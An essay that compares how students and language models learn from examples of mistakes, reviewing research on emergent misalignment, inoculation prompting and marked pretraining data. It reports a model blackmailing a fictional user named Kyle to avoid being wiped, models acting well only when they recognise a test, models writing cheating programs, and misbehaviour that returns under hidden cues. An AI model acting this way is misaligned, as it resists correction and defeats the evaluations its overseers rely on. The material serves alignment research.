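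Good explanations seem to help both students and models, as they did with the bat-and-ball problem. Bishop's students practiced each rule on many kinds of cases, and Kutasov's and Chua's models also did better with varied material. There is little evidence in either group that naming the error caused the improvement.

But the models got far more practice than the students. Van Peppen and colleagues gave each student four practice problems. The advice dataset, small for a model, had 3 million tokens, which is more than 2 million words, or about 25 novels. The stories and the documents about the constitution eventually grew to more than 300 million tokens. A student's learning might also transfer further if she could study thousands of worked dilemmas, but the results on models can't show that a few good explanations would have the same effect.

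Models also start with different knowledge than students do. A student who ignores sample size may never have learned the rule and would then need to be taught it. The model that blackmailed Kyle had already learned what blackmail is and that people object to it. Its training had to change how it used that knowledge, which may be why so little advice had such a large effect.

The most serious difference is that a model may behave well only because it recognizes a test. Students can do this too, but Sellier and colleagues could avoid this by hiding their test in another class. It is harder to hide a test from a model that has trained on thousands of similar scenarios.

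*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misconduct unexpectedly fell to zero. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same work, explains that the model had realized when it was being tested. Lindsey's team then suppressed this awareness by intervening in the model's internal activity, so that the audit before release would be more informative.

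Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the blackmail test. That training may have taught it to recognize such cases as well as to behave well in them, although other parts of its training could have done so too. Either way, its near-zero blackmail rate is weak evidence of how it would behave if it thought the situation was real.

The risk that models recognize the test is less of a worry when comparing kinds of training. Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 finished their first round of training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so they can't have read about them during that round. The advice data contained no scenarios like the test, so it gave the model less opportunity to learn what such a test looks like. But a model could still find a scenario suspicious because it is so contrived, with Kyle's affair and the plan to wipe the model both revealed in the same batch of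 email.

Looking for such suspicions in a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model may recognize a test without showing it in the text.

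## When showing a model bad behavior makes it worse

We don't expect students who study twenty *post hoc* arguments to start making them, but fine-tuning makes a language model more likely to produce the kind of text it is trained to produce. If that text is bad, the model may get worse, sometimes in ways that have little to do with the training data.

### Writing an error and judging one

A fine-tuning example usually has a prompt and a response, and training makes only the response more likely, so it matters where an error appears. If the prompt contains the mayor's argument about the street lamps and the response explains that the town needed a comparison, the model practices judging the argument. But the model would practice making the error if the user asked why burglaries fell and the response was the mayor's argument.

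Wang, Yue and Chen's critique training put the error in the prompt. Other models improved after training on responses that contained wrong mathematics solutions, but those solutions also included plenty of sound steps to imitate.

Adding a warning to the text a model learns to write doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false or as fiction, and the models then treated the claim as true. They also report that training on conversations flagged as malicious can make a model adopt the malicious behavior. They think a model can learn a claim together with its warning, but that the result is unstable and further training tends to undo it.

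Pan and colleagues' mathematics model also wrote mistakes during training, but it made fewer of them afterward. Following each mistake with an explanation and correction may protect a model better than a warning alone.

### Insecure code and its classroom version

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) report the best-known case of bad examples broadly damaging a model's behavior. They fine-tuned models on coding tasks in which every response contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the response didn't mention. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck.

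Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces many other kinds. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that after GPT-4o was trained on coding tasks that showed such behavior, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. The rate rose to 65 percent when the questions came in a format that resembled the coding tasks. Models trained this way praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Hardly any of the lessons for students achieved this kind of far transfer.

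Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One had secure code in response to the same requests. It didn't cause broad misalignment, so practice at coding wasn't the problem. The other had the same insecure code as the original, but the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. This didn't cause broad misalignment either.

The classroom control matters because both models practiced writing the same flawed code, and only the stated reason for writing it differed. If writing bad code were enough to misalign a model, both should have become misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that training shifts a model toward the kind of assistant that would give such a response. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's program probably means harm, while someone who writes the same flaw for a teacher is being helpful.

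Other results fit this explanation. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research in which models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad data developed similar internal representations of misalignment. The researchers argue that general misalignment is a more stable solution for a model than a bad habit confined to one task. The data doesn't have to be harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found some emergent misalignment in models trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The link between odd taste in music and bad character is less obvious, but the model may associate the two.

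The classroom framing did not prevent misalignment as fully as it first appeared to. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the classroom data and got almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they added a note saying that the user was preparing materials for a class, 7.1 percent of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. In GPT-4o the effect was tiny, at 0.3 percent. So the classroom framing mostly kept the bad behavior out of ordinary conversations, but in GPT-4.1 some of it appeared when the prompt mentioned a class.

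Emergent misalignment varies a lot between models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen coding model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt on 12 open models that found consistent misalignment in only two. It also cites a study in which the misalignment rate was well under 1 percent and even the classroom version left a model significantly worse than before training.

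The length of training matters too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved copies of models at intervals during training on insecure code. In the runs that led to emergent misalignment, the models had on average learned 93 percent of the coding behavior before any misalignment appeared. Stopping early could have avoided most of the misalignment without changing the data.

### Asking for the bad behavior during training

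The classroom control suggests that a developer could stop bad behavior from spreading by adding a stated reason for it to the training data. Two teams published this idea in October 2025 under the same name, inoculation prompting. During training, the prompt explicitly asks for the unwanted behavior. Afterward, the developer removes the request, and the behavior mostly disappears.

In their simplest experiment, which did not involve misconduct, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers to grade-school math problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. In some runs, they used the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) to request Spanish, and in others to request capitals. They then tested the models with a neutral prompt requesting only a helpful, concise assistant.

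| Request in the training prompt | Answers in capitalized English | Answers in Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Capitals | 0% | 96% |

Every training answer had both traits, yet the inoculated models mostly showed only the trait that the training prompt hadn't requested. The model that had been told to speak Spanish answered in English, although none of its answers in this training were in English. The result depends on the wording of the test prompt, though. When that prompt didn't ask for concise answers, only 35 percent of the model's answers were in capitalized English.

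The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example of insecure code. When tested without that sentence, the trained models still wrote insecure code but rarely gave misaligned answers to other questions.

In the other *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can still learn something useful from inoculated data. They trained a small Qwen model only on programs that cheated, passing one visible test but failing on other inputs. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, probably because it still learned proper syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating programs.

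Another of their experiments resembles a lesson on an error category. Llama 3 8B learned to predict the scores of restaurant reviews from data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly. During training, the inoculation prompt included the statement that reviews mentioning ambiance have higher scores. The model then relied on the pattern less, and the best prompt restored most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data.

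A teacher would do the opposite and tell students not to trust the pattern. The prompt also didn't explain why a correlation can mislead. The model did not learn one misleading correlation, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it became better at spotting them in general.

### Why a request might prevent learning

Tan and colleagues think that inoculation works by making the training data less surprising. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) puts this idea into a formula. For any training answer, it compares the answer's probability with and without the request:

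*A* = log *P*(answer, with the request) − log *P*(answer, without it)

Suppose a model gives a capitalized answer with probability 0.02, or 0.90 if the prompt asks for capitals. The loss on an answer is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so it is 3.9 without the request and 0.1 with it. *A* is the difference, 3.8. The request removes nearly all of the loss, so training with it has little left to change.

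If this is right, prompts that bring out the bad behavior more strongly before training should also inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues found that they usually do, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. The approach failed in a fifth setting, where the untrained model didn't follow instructions and none of the prompts brought out cheating.

The prompt also has to mean something to the model. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Alice" speaks German and "Bob" speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice," and the model kept speaking Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first training step, the Alice prompt didn't inoculate the model, and it spoke German as Bob too. The result was much weaker in a similar experiment where Alice wrote in capitals.

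Another explanation is that the model learns to behave differently when the training prompt is missing. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) summarizes an argument by Riché and Warncke that training with a fixed prompt can tie any trait in the data to that prompt, including traits the prompt doesn't mention. Some of the apparent benefit would then come from testing the model under a prompt it hadn't trained with. This may well explain part of the benefit, but it can't explain all of it, because irrelevant prompts worked much less well in both teams' experiments. For example, an instruction not to write in the programming language C# did little to prevent cheating.

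Inoculation also has practical weaknesses. The developer has to know about the bad behavior in advance to ask for it, and small changes in wording can matter. In one experiment by Wichers and colleagues, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced its tendency to agree with mistakes, but the same instruction with "respond" instead of "behave" worked far less well. In preliminary tests, longer training seemed to weaken the effect. Two of the six models they tested also became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

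### Marking good and bad text in pretraining

Before either of these teams, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labeled bad text in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They did it much earlier in training, during pretraining, which is a model's first round of training. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, meaning insults, threats and the like. The researchers put one marker before acceptable sentences and another before toxic ones. The model learned to predict both kinds of text, and afterward the researchers started its output with the marker for acceptable sentences.

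The model trained on marked text produced output with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without markers. Training with markers from the start worked better than adding them in fine-tuning after normal training, and the model did about as well on tests of ability as one trained normally. But the models were very small, with 124 million parameters. The classifier that marked the training text also scored the output, so the models may partly have learned to avoid whatever that classifier flags.

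These markers were almost pure labels, since they came with no explanation and the model had to learn their meaning from the examples. They worked where Mayne and colleagues' warnings failed, possibly because Korbak and colleagues supplied the good marker whenever the model generated text. Mayne and colleagues' models had no such reminder of which kind of text to produce.

Researchers have since tried other kinds of marks. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) labeled training text with its source. Putting Wikipedia's address before the model's output made the output less toxic. This also worked on a model trained without the labels, though less well. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scattered a warning marker through unsafe passages. While the trained model writes, a search procedure steers it away from continuations likely to lead to that marker.

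In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) combined marking with inoculation. They invented a "quarantine" token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing AIs that misbehave when the token is present and behave well otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the prompt. When they tested it without the token, it gave risky advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. On tests of other misconduct, the rates were 17 and 41 percent.

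Those are large reductions, but ordinary inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about as well on the other tests. The method also hardly worked on a smaller model of the same family. Misconduct was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and rose again with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that negation neglect may be one reason, because every document describes misbehavior while restricting it to quarantine.

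The meaning of the token mattered less than they had hoped. They also tried documents in which the token made an AI do something harmless, such as relate every question to baking, or didn't change its behavior. These reduced misconduct outside the risky advice by 13 points on average, compared with 20 points for the documents about unsafe behavior. This lends some support to Riché and Warncke's argument that a model will tie part of what it learns to almost any distinctive training context.

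### When the behavior comes back

Labels have a large effect in these studies, unlike the names of errors in most of the earlier studies. But the labels here function differently, mostly by controlling when a behavior appears. The model can still produce the behavior, and it hasn't necessarily become any better at judging it. Kutasov and colleagues had a more ambitious aim in training on reasons for good conduct.

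This is also the strongest objection to relying on labels, because a bad behavior that depends on a cue can return with the cue, and developers may not know all the cues. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on five sets of bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time without a system prompt and 48.1 percent of the time with the training prompt restored. Some of that increase may be obedience, since the prompt is an instruction to be malicious.

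Dubiński and colleagues found that after they inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code, even prompts as innocent as "You are a direct, honest assistant" led it to give misaligned answers. The same prompts didn't have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code, so obedience can't explain the misaligned answers.

In one experiment, they trained models on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favorite composer. Each of the 90 questions called for an unusual answer format. When asked their name and told to answer in that format, the trained models answered "Hitler" 31 percent of the time. Inoculating with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most runs when the test had no system prompt. When the test included the inoculation prompt, the rate was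 close to 100 percent, compared with 31 percent without inoculation.

An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the Hitler persona back in many answers. The models apparently responded more to the label's words than to its meaning. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, because only prompts very close to it revived the behavior. But a developer wouldn't know in advance which kind of prompt she had chosen.

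Reading prompts is not enough to find the dangerous cues. Kwon and colleagues measured how similar each test prompt was to the inoculation prompt, both in its text and in the internal activity it produced in the model. For misaligned answers in the 7-billion-parameter models, internal similarity predicted the behavior's return better than textual similarity did (correlations of 0.89 and 0.67). In a parallel experiment with capital letters, textual similarity did not help predict it at all. O'Brien and colleagues invented a token that no ordinary prompt would contain, to avoid accidental cues. Yet when they only told the model, in ordinary text, that it was in "quarantine mode," it gave risky advice 51 percent of the time, slightly more often than the model that had never seen the documents.

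A model can form such a link even when nobody has added a label. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, including one from a user who is bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of answers were misaligned.

Some changes to inoculation reduce the problem. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that leaving the inoculation prompt off some clean examples made the unwanted behavior leak less under other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found that it also helps to train a model on answers it wrote itself, which cut GPT-4.1's misaligned answers under the original inoculation prompt from 21.6 to 11.6 percent. They also report that Anthropic reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent by using inoculation in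 reinforcement learning, and has started using the method to train Claude. Some unwanted behavior may still appear in response to certain cues, but that is much better than having it appear everywhere.

But a developer who relies on inoculation can easily conclude that the bad behavior is gone when it is only harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues point out that even a broad set of tests may miss it unless the tests include cues from the bad training data. A developer is unlikely to guess those cues, such as a question about a fishing trip, unless she knows exactly which examples are bad, and in that case she can often just remove them.
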